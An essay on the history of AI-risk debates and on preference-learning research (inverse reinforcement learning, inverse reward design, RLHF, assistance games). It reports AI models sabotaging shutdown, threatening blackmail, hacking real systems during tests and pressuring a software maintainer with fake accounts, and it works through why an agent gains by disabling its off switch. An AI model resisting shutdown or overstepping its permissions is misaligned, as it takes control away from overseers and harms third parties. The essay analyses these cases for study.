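In February 2015 a journalist writing *The case against killer robots* for Splinter asked Andrew Ng about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. Ng, who had written the first IRL algorithms with Russell, was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. He compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might face a crisis in a few hundred years, with people dying of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was more worried about jobs. Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

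Ng cited machine translation as evidence. The best systems had processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and he saw no way to get there from the software his teams were writing.

Russell replied in 2019 that when to start working on a solution depends on how long it will take as well as on how far away the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. He also thought overpopulation on Mars was the wrong comparison, because no one is moving billions of people there, while companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering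 what people would breathe when they arrived.

We can put the asteroid argument in numbers. If the danger is $T$ years away and preparation takes $S$ years, work has to begin within $T - S$ years. If $T$ were 300 and $S$ were 50, work could safely wait 250 years. But Ng said he did not know whether the danger was hundreds or thousands of years away, and in a poll of leading AI researchers that MIRI cites, the median date for a 10 percent chance of human-level AI was 2024. Anyone who takes that chance seriously can't wait, because $T$ may be smaller than $S$.

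Ng's other reason was that he would not know what to do. Astronomers know what an asteroid is, but in 2015 nobody knew what a superhuman machine would look like. He and Russell agreed about the mathematics in their 2000 paper, but they had come to disagree about this problem. In Ng's later work on apprenticeship learning, a bad reward function was a nuisance that engineers could fix on the next attempt. Russell had come to think that engineers might not get a next attempt with a sufficiently capable machine. By the month of Ng's interview, Russell had proposed a way to work on the problem using inverse reinforcement learning, the method that he and Ng had developed together.

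### Etzioni's survey of AI fellows, 2016

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had a different complaint. He had argued, in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reprints, that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". In 2016 he also set out to show that experts did not share it. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf. It quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results in percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

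| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published these figures in MIT Technology Review in September, under a headline denying that experts consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He treated 25 years as the limit of the foreseeable future. By that measure, according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, 92 percent of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable future. He also printed comments from the fellows, including one who expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never", and another who called Bostrom the Donald Trump of AI.

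Russell was among the 54 fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was annoyed at being counted as unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but reported the answers as if he had asked whether it was dangerous. They wrote that the same data would have supported a headline saying that 75 percent of experts consider superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had asked about the danger in his poll of the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

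The dates in the two surveys are also compatible. In Bostrom's poll, the researchers' median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2050. A fellow who held that view in 2016 would have had to tick "more than 25 years", even if they also saw a 10 percent chance by 2024. Fellows could give only one date, so the survey could not record that second belief, which is the one that matters for deciding whether to prepare.

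Neither survey was strong evidence about the profession as a whole. Of the 193 fellows Etzioni surveyed, 113 did not reply, and only 31 percent of the people Bostrom and his co-author approached across all their groups replied. Researchers who find the subject absurd may be less likely to respond, or more likely if it irritates them. In a response printed below the article, Etzioni apologized for quoting the comparison with Trump and said that scientists should assess the risk of AI with data, but he did not address the objection that he had collected no data on risk.

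Katja Grace, John Salvatier and collaborators including Dafoe gathered better data the same year in a survey of machine learning researchers, described in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The blog Slate Star Codex described an odd pattern in the answers, in which researchers could accept that badly chosen goals might make AI dangerous and still see little reason to study the problem. Sixty-three percent thought work on it less valuable than work on other problems in the field, and only about 8 percent thought it more valuable. Most of the profession was evidently closer to Ng than to Pinker, in that it rejected Russell's sense of urgency more than his reasoning.

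Other researchers shared the doubts of the 20 fellows who answered "never". A major 2016 report by AI100, a long-running study of the future of AI, described superhuman robots as probably not even possible. Russell wrote that he had never before seen serious AI researchers say this in public, and compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure. He suspected that they were uniting against a perceived attack. That was a guess about their motives, but he was right that the report gave no argument.

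### The coffee argument and Yann LeCun

Russell's best-known argument is that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, June 2016), he wrote that the robot might even kill anyone who could interfere. In 2017 he told Vanity Fair that Yann LeCun, the deep learning pioneer who led AI research at Facebook, kept denying that machines would have any reason to protect themselves, although people had explained the reason to him "in very simple terms". LeCun reasonably took the remark as an insult to his intelligence.

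On September 26, 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American, developing Pinker's point with examples from zoology. They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. We assume that intelligence and dominance go together because intelligence helped our ancestors to dominate one another. Animals evolved a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants. Machines have no such history, they argued, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals we choose.

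LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed. Russell described a small Markov decision process (MDP) in which a robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that switches off the person first. Russell wrote that the best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of the robot being switched off. He called this "a simple mathematical observation" that LeCun could not dispute.

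The calculation is the same as for disabling the off switch. Let $V$ be the value of an uninterrupted delivery and $p$ the chance that the person stops it. Leaving the button alone is worth $(1-p)V$. If pressing it takes no time and has no other consequences, pressing is worth $V$, a gain of $pV$.

Russell's phrase "however small" depends on the button being free. Suppose pressing it delays the coffee by one minute. The robot then expects $\gamma V$ instead of $V$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and it should press only if

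$$\gamma V > (1-p)V, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \gamma.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot should leave the person alone unless the chance of shutdown is above 10 percent. With a factor of 0.999, the limit falls to 0.1 percent. In this model, a machine with a long task and a high discount factor is therefore much more dangerous than one with a low discount factor.

Zador raised a version of this objection. He argued that attacking people is risky for a robot because others will retaliate. If they would destroy the robot with probability $q$, attacking makes sense only when $q$ is less than $p$, and Zador thought such cases extremely rare. A robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its switch. Russell answered that he had proved something about the MDP he had defined, and that changing the numbers did not refute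 it. He added that he wanted to avoid a robot nobody can switch off, whether or not it harms anyone. Russell was right about the second point, but Zador's complaint about the first was fair, because a toy model can prove that a danger is possible, but they disagreed about how likely it was.

LeCun said he understood the argument and thought it applied only to a fantasy world. He gave five reasons:

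- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay switched on.
- Only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without "safeguard terms" in the objective.
- Only an incompetent one would leave out a way to add new terms when something goes wrong.
- Any machine is physically vulnerable, and even a virus can kill something far more intelligent than itself.
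- A second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists.

The safeguard terms do remove the problem as Russell stated it. If harming a person subtracts more than $pV$ from the robot's score, the robot will not press the button. But it may lock the kitchen door instead, and the designer would then need another term to prevent that. Richard Mallah, who joined the thread to defend Russell, said there were too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective. LeCun compared the safeguards to brakes. He wrote that a car without brakes would of course kill people, but asked why anyone would build one. The comparison holds only if designers know what the safeguards have to prevent. Brakes only have to stop one kind of motion, but safeguards have to cover every way a capable planner could avoid shutdown, because it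 will look for the one with the smallest penalty.

Russell called the idea of a defending machine terrifying and joked about the National Rifle Association. Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, reasoned that such a machine could have a faulty objective of its own. LeCun preferred to think of it as a police force with authority only over machines. When LeCun proposed using one AI system to set the objectives of another, as one network evaluates another's output in some image generators, Bengio replied that, in his experience, such evaluators tend to be biased. A generator trained against a fixed evaluator learns to produce a single kind of output that happens to score well.

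### Correcting objectives at Facebook

The exchange about Facebook itself was the closest the thread came to evidence. Russell had named click maximization as a faulty objective already in use. LeCun replied that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this settled the matter, because LeCun had said that only extremely stupid people would put the wrong objective into a super-powerful machine, and Facebook had done so with a system that reached billions of people for hours every day.

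LeCun called the episode unremarkable. He argued that people correct side effects when they emerge, as societies have done with laws and contracts for thousands of years. He said machines should be easier to correct than people or companies because engineers can change their objectives directly. He also proposed making part of every autonomous machine's objective trainable, so that its handlers could teach it good behavior without rewriting code.

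Both accounts of these events were accurate. The company had chosen a bad objective and then replaced it, which it could do because the ranking algorithm could not plan against its engineers. In 2014 the Wired editor Kevin Kelly, who responded on Edge alongside Pinker, had asked what advantage a machine could get from making its program unalterable. MIRI answered that a machine is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal tomorrow. A machine that treats its objective as final has the same reason to block LeCun's updates as to block its off switch. Russell's proposal differs from LeCun's trainable objective only on this point, because Russell's machine treats a correction as information about what it was supposed to be doing all along.

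LeCun wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. He argued that nobody designed fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity, but that they pursue a fixed objective, profit, and had outmaneuvered the rest of the human race for five decades. LeCun thought companies supported his own side, because he considered them superhuman entities that the law mostly keeps in line, though he admitted that this occasionally fails.

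He also argued that no AI system in 2019 was autonomous in the relevant sense, because engineers trained a system in advance and it then did its task without regard to the objective. He wrote that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were arguing about the sex of angels. Ng had raised the same objection earlier, and Russell had an answer by then. He replied that we don't need to know how a future system will get better at achieving a fixed objective to see that getting better at the wrong one is bad.

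Bengio summed up the dispute by suggesting that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the alignment problem, and Russell was not. LeCun never gave such a number, but two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do. A 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to nearly 8 million deaths on average. Bengio liked Russell's idea of machines that are unsure of their objectives and avoid actions that might hurt people. He did not expect superhuman machines soon, but thought it was not too early to start working on the problem.

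The thread changed few minds. A critic in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* made the same point and found both sides confused. Russell's tone probably didn't help. Slate Star Codex's 2020 review of *Human Compatible* says he isn't exactly "oozing respect" for the sceptics in the book either.

### Melanie Mitchell on intelligence and common sense

To accompany the book, Russell wrote an op-ed for The New York Times, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted. He argued that machines have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them. A few weeks later, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected this picture in the same newspaper, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019). She began with one of Russell's examples, a superintelligent climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating people. She doubted that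 a machine could surpass every human in general wisdom and social skills yet lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted this.

In Mitchell's view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system. Emotions, biases and a sense of self may be part of what makes it general, and nobody can remove them and keep the rest. She borrowed an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered perhaps not. Our neurons do elaborate calculations all the time, but we can't use them to add up a grocery bill, and an intelligent program might have no better access to its own hardware. Mitchell concluded that a generally intelligent machine would acquire its objectives along with its other qualities, by growing up in human society, and that its values and social judgment would restrain it. She admitted she couldn't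 prove this. She expected general AI to take many decades, if not centuries.

Russell had already answered a simpler form of the argument from Brooks, who thought that any program clever enough to subvert society for its goals would understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agreed that the program might understand this, but argued that it would have no reason to stop if its objective omitted the things people were losing. In his example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

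Russell shows that high intelligence and an inhuman goal can coexist in principle, which works against Brooks but doesn't fully answer Mitchell. Her claim is about what engineers will be able to build, so she could accept the principle and still insist that every practical route to general intelligence depends on human culture. A better objection to her is the successful con artist, who grew up in human society, has excellent social judgment, and uses it to defraud people.

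### What has happened since

AI has advanced faster than the sceptics expected. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public AI models complete half of a set of software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Brooks had hoped for AI comparable to a lizard by 2044. Ng was partly right in 2015 that progress would need new algorithms, but the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrived two years later rather than hundreds of years later. The fellows' forecast for superintelligence runs to 2041 and could still come true. Russell was also cautious about timing, and in 2016 he thought there were probably decades left to plan.

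LeCun's remark that no AI system is autonomous was fair in 2019 but is no longer true, since companies now sell agents that make and revise their own plans. Tests have also cast doubt on his claim that machines will not protect themselves unless someone builds in the instinct. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence*, a secondary summary, reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail, and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown more than 90 percent of the time. No one had programmed these models to want to survive. But they had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including stories about machines that refuse to die, so they may have been imitating a character rather than reasoning, as in Russell's coffee-fetching example, that a machine can't finish its task if it is switched off. Russell's argument predicts the behavior, but that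 doesn't establish that it happened for the reason he gave.

The incidents of 2026 bear on a different part of the dispute. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration error gave them access to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Russell had described this kind of harm on Edge, in which a system without malice or lust for power pursues a task with too little regard for anything else. The incidents are not an example of the coffee argument, because Anthropic did not report that the models fought a shutdown, and it found no attempt to hide what they had done. They also differ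 from Russell's MDP, because nobody had given Claude a single fixed reward to maximize.

A separate case bears on Mitchell's argument. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the situation and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that this would be harmful. So the model had the common sense that Mitchell expected of an intelligent machine, and had acquired it from human culture, much as she predicted, but this knowledge did not restrain it. Still, one model in one scenario can't show that models will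 usually act against what they understand, and the literal-minded climate machine looks less realistic now than it did in 2019.

LeCun can point out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. What happened afterwards also fits his forecast that engineers would correct mistakes as they appeared. People noticed the failures, published them, and trained later Claude models that attacked less often in the replays. OpenAI likewise found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release and canceled it. But the newer Claude models also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Russell was also worried about systems capable enough to stop their makers from correcting them, and none of these systems was that capable.

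Of the people in these debates, Bengio has moved the furthest. In 2019 he praised *Human Compatible* but acted mostly as a mediator. By 2023 he and Max Tegmark were arguing in public that AI threatens human existence. LeCun and Mitchell took the other side, and Mitchell called such talk "ungrounded speculation", according to a participant in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. She had also debated Russell on the subject in February 2021. Ng's company still held his old position in its January 2024 letter, *The World Needs More Intelligence*, where it regretted that businesses had persuaded so many people that AI is scary. Pinker had listed Russell in a 2018 book among experts who were not worried about AI. When a critic objected, Pinker defended the list in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), though he and Russell recorded a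 friendly podcast together the next year.

Bengio and LeCun still disagreed in February 2026. According to AI Artist in Process' blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), Bengio said at a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives. His position goes further than Russell's, since Russell wants machines to have a goal and to be unsure what it requires. It also revives the idea of an oracle, which Russell had questioned in his early slides.

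## How machine learning researchers used and criticized the program

While Pinker and LeCun were disputing whether the danger was real, other researchers worked on technical problems raised by Russell's proposal. Some extended it to new kinds of evidence about people's preferences, while others tried to show that no amount of evidence would be enough to determine those preferences.

### New kinds of evidence

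In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh asked how often a machine would surprise its owner while it learned her preferences. Singh was one of CHAI's founding investigators. In their model, the owner has the same general preferences in every task, such as staying healthy and obeying the law, and each task adds its own reward. The machine proposes a policy for the task. If the policy falls short of her best policy by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, she shows the machine what she would have done.

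A machine that can choose the tasks learns quickly. Suppose the owner's dislike of walking across the lawn measures between 0 and 1. The machine sets a task in which crossing the lawn earns her a reward of 0.5. If she crosses it, her dislike is at most 0.5, and the next task offers 0.25. Each task halves the range, so ten tasks narrow it to about 0.001. In 1998, Russell had recommended varied conditions for the same reason.

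If the world chooses the tasks, the machine learns more slowly. For a reward that depends on $d$ features, Amin and colleagues prove that their algorithm makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,065, however many tasks the machine performs. The theorem counts mistakes without limiting the harm each one does, so the owner has to check proposals before the machine carries them out. Amin and colleagues also argue that a bad policy she fails to recognize should not count as a mistake, which is convenient for the theorem but less so for her.

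Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an algorithm on an idea that also appears in Russell's 2019 slides, that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The algorithm sees only the present state of a room, $s_0$. For each possible reward function $\theta$, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

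$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

In one test, a toy train runs on batteries. It started with two spares, and the robot finds one left and the train still running. The robot infers that the owner wants the train to run, and delivers the last battery when it is needed, although its instructions mention only reaching a door. Under two rival methods, which penalize changes to the surroundings, using the battery counts as damage, so the robot lets the train stop.

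The algorithm failed in a room where the vase stood far from any route the owner would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could not tell from the intact vase that she did, and broke it. The rooms were tiny simulations, and the robot knew in advance how they worked. Lindner, Shah and colleagues later replaced that knowledge with learned models in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single snapshot.

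*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) modeled a robot helping a person who is still discovering her preferences, like a gambler testing slot machines.

### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues including Russell, addresses the weak point of the standard model, the objective that a designer writes down. It proposes that a robot treat a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when writing it.

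"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice who programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects the robot to encounter dirt paths and grass, and she wants it to keep off the grass, but she doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write reward functions that produce good behavior on the map she is thinking of, the training map $\tilde{M}$. If $w^*$ stands for the weights she really has and $\tilde{w}$ for the weights she writes down, then

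$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\right).$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ lists the average feature totals, such as squares of grass crossed, for a robot that follows $\tilde{w}$ on the training map, and $\beta$ measures how well the designer chooses rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer $w^*$ from $\tilde{w}$.

Suppose a shortcut on the training map crosses five squares of grass. Alice either loses 1 point of reward for each square the robot crosses or doesn't mind grass at all, and she loses 2 points in either case if the robot takes the detour. She can write a reward function that sends the robot around the grass or one that sends it across. If she minds grass, she loses 2 points with the detour and 5 with the shortcut, so with $\beta = 1$ she writes the detour version 95 percent of the time. If she doesn't mind, she writes it only 12 percent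 of the time. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely and received the detour version should be 89 percent sure that she minds.

The robot's belief about lava does not change, because the training map contains no lava. The robot would have behaved the same way there whatever weight the designer had given lava in the reward function, so the weight she chose is no evidence of how she wants the robot to treat it.

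A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still drive into lava, because it would act on the average of the rewards it considers possible, as in the paperclip game. If weights of −5, 0 and 5 for lava are equally likely, the average is 0 and the robot drives straight in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample of those it considers plausible, so it goes around the lava. They admit that it would also go around an unexpected heap of gold, and they thought the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking Alice.

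They tested the method on simulated maps, adding lava to 5 percent of the terrain after training. Their robot entered the lava much less often than one that took its reward function literally, even when it had no category for lava and received only 50 numerical readings for each square. The task was much harder for every method when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. No human designers took part, so the experiment does not show whether real designers make the kind of error the formula assumes.

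### Why more data might not be enough

Paul Christiano considered goal inference a particularly promising approach to AI safety, but thought it lacked an essential part. In a 2015 post, he imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" and judged it wide open.

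A machine that perfectly predicts a city planner's decisions can copy her, including her mistakes. The difficulty arises when the machine is meant to do better than she does, because it then has to identify which decisions were mistakes. If she approves a road that makes traffic worse, she may have misjudged the traffic or wanted the road for some other reason. Both explanations can fit the record equally well, so researchers can't choose between them with their usual method of picking the model that predicts best.

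Christiano thought simple models of human error were good enough for driving across town, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doubted that people are rational agents with some noise added. He wrote that a principled search for what the brain optimizes would most likely end at reproductive success, which few people would want a machine to maximize for them.

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans added that an observer's model of a person can be wrong even if it describes her biases correctly. Machine learning is good at predicting what researchers can observe, but much less reliable at recovering the hidden causes. In practice, the records of each person are also often short. A student who studies every evening may hate studying but want the degree. If the record covers only one month, enjoying homework would explain it just as well, and a machine that inferred this would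 offer her more homework after she graduated. Christiano's complete table would remove this problem, but nobody has one.

The usual models of behavior are also very simple. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate name optimal choice and two versions of noisy choice as the most common, and note that the true relationship between preferences and behavior is far more complex. A small error in the model can greatly distort the inferred preferences. Suppose a forester gives up 100 today to plant trees that will mature in 50 years. If her discount factor is 0.95 a year, the mature forest must be worth at least 1,300 to her. An observer who assumes 0.9 will conclude that it is worth at least 19,400.

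### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized Christiano's worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

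Suppose a woman eats fruit at breakfast and cake late at night.

| Her planner | What she wants | What a robot should serve at night |
|---|---|---|
| Takes what she wants most | Fruit in the morning, cake at night | Cake |
| Takes what she wants least | Cake in the morning, fruit at night | Fruit |
| Takes fruit in the morning and cake at night, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular | Either |
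| Takes what she wants most, but gives in to cake when tired | Fruit at both times | Fruit |

All four explanations predict every meal correctly. A scientist could learn about a bee's fear by taking away the spider, but changing the woman's situation won't show which explanation is right. Whatever she does in the new situation, any reward function can be paired with a planner that would produce that behavior.

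The robot can't solve the problem by hedging either. Suppose the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so that a wrong choice loses 2. If the robot serves cake with probability $q$, it loses $2q$ on average if she wants fruit and $2(1-q)$ if she wants cake. One of these is always at least 1, half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the robot follows, it risks at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

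When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and prove that this preference does not help in any reasonable programming language. A programmer can turn the first row of the table into the second just by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner, so a preference for simplicity cannot separate what the woman wants from its exact opposite. The third row is close to the shortest explanation possible, since it consists of her behavior and a reward of zero.

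They also conjecture that the explanation most people would find sensible is longer than these, because it has to specify when she gives in and how strongly. Their evidence is that judgments about what is rational vary with the culture, the individual, and even the order of the questions.

Russell's early work suggests one possible solution, which is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited computing time. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely difficult to carry out and that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

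The theorem leaves room for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to work if the designer adds assumptions. People judge one another's motives every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building them into machines. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that people do not systematically choose what they want least, which eliminates the second row. Choosing between the first row and the last is harder, and the woman's friends might disagree about it. Her regrets would need interpreting too, like the smoker's. A machine that learns from behavior, as Russell's third principle requires, therefore also needs a theory of human error, which has to come partly from its designers.

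### The case for assistance

This result also applies to assistance games, because the robot still needs a model of how a person's preferences affect her actions. Shah, Russell and eight colleagues defended assistance games on other grounds in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), comparing them with systems that learn a reward function in one stage and act on it in another. An assistance game combines the stages, so the robot can act while it is still learning and choose its questions based on what it plans to do.

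Suppose a robot has an hour to make dinner. Its owner will be home in 40 minutes and wants either soup or curry, but the robot doesn't know which. A robot that must finish learning before it acts will wait for her. A robot in an assistance game can chop the onions that both dishes need and ask her when she comes in. It also has no reason to ask whether she likes saffron if there is none in the house. This is a good argument for combining learning and action when the robot has a sound model of its owner, but it doesn't explain how to get that model.

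### Training on human comparisons

*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on the bandit paper, describes a very naive version of the plan people had at the time, which was to run IRL on something like the whole internet, recover a reward function for human values, and train an AI system to maximize it. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 a month after the bandit paper appeared, and language models soon gave researchers a much larger record of human behavior.

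Developers did use the internet, but to train networks to predict text. They then trained the networks to imitate examples of good answers, and finally used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its basic form, people see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r$ that fits their choices:

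$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shares the central idea of IRL, inferring a reward from human choices. If 90 percent of people prefer response A to response B, A's score should be about 2.2 higher than B's. The formula relating scores to choices is the same kind that Ziebart and colleagues had used for drivers choosing routes. Christiano was the lead author of the 2017 paper that made RLHF work with deep neural networks.

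In RLHF, people compare responses to provide scores, but the model isn't in a shared game with a partner whose goal it has to discover. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, describe two consequences in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Training can reward deception, because a response that fools the judges scores as high as a good one. The model also has little reason to ask what the user meant, because people usually judge a single response.

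Suppose a user asks a model for a summary without saying who will read it. A summary based on a guess about the reader scores 0.6 on average. Asking who the reader is scores 0.4 when people judge the question alone, but it leads to a summary that scores 0.95. Training on single responses therefore rewards guessing, while training on the outcome of the whole conversation rewards asking.

Russell also objects to training by imitation. People write to persuade, sell things, win affection or keep their jobs, and a network that learns to reproduce their writing may acquire these aims and pursue them for itself. In 2015 he had wanted a robot to learn about its owner's taste for coffee without acquiring that taste, and training by imitation does not ensure this. The chatbots that resisted shutdown may have acquired a human aim in this way, but a model can produce a character's words without having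 a lasting aim of its own.

Deep learning is a problem for Russell's remedy too. Assistance games assume that engineers can give the robot its goal directly. With a neural network, they choose only what to reward during training, and training finds some network that scores well. A network that asks sensible questions throughout training may still do something else in a situation unlike any it was trained on.

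### Building houses in Minecraft

Until 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant work in a simulated piece of the computer game Minecraft that measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house they are building. Both receive a reward of 1 whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 for each mistake.

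Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the basic version, the assistant contributed nothing to the house, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and it learned not to build. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, along with other adjustments, raised its share of the house to 7 percent. They warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building. In an assistance game it has no such incentive, because it is also rewarded for the person's blocks.

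Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from DeepMind's AlphaZero then uses these predictions to test sequences of actions. If the network estimates an 80 percent probability that a position should hold a brick, placing one earns 0.6 on average. At 40 percent, it loses 0.2 on average, so the assistant does better to work elsewhere until it has more evidence. In the same test, this assistant built 27 percent of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200.

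The assistant also needed a simulated person to practice with, which made it possible to test criticisms by Christiano and others. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models of them. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80 percent of a house. Models trained to maximize reward had finished at least 99 percent, and the best pure imitation models about 41 percent. A model that combined imitation with planning reached 75 percent. Assistants that had practiced with the reward-maximizing models performed worst, so the usual assumption that people are almost perfectly rational did hurt performance.

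Because the experimenters had given each participant a blueprint, they already knew the reward function and had to learn only the planner, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem did not arise. No one can give a machine a similar specification of what a person wants from life.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two that they had trained more like commercial products. One predicted the person's next action, much as a program for completing code does. They trained the other further to imitate an expert human assistant. All three worked with the simulated person who combined imitation and planning:

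| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people took part in a separate study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

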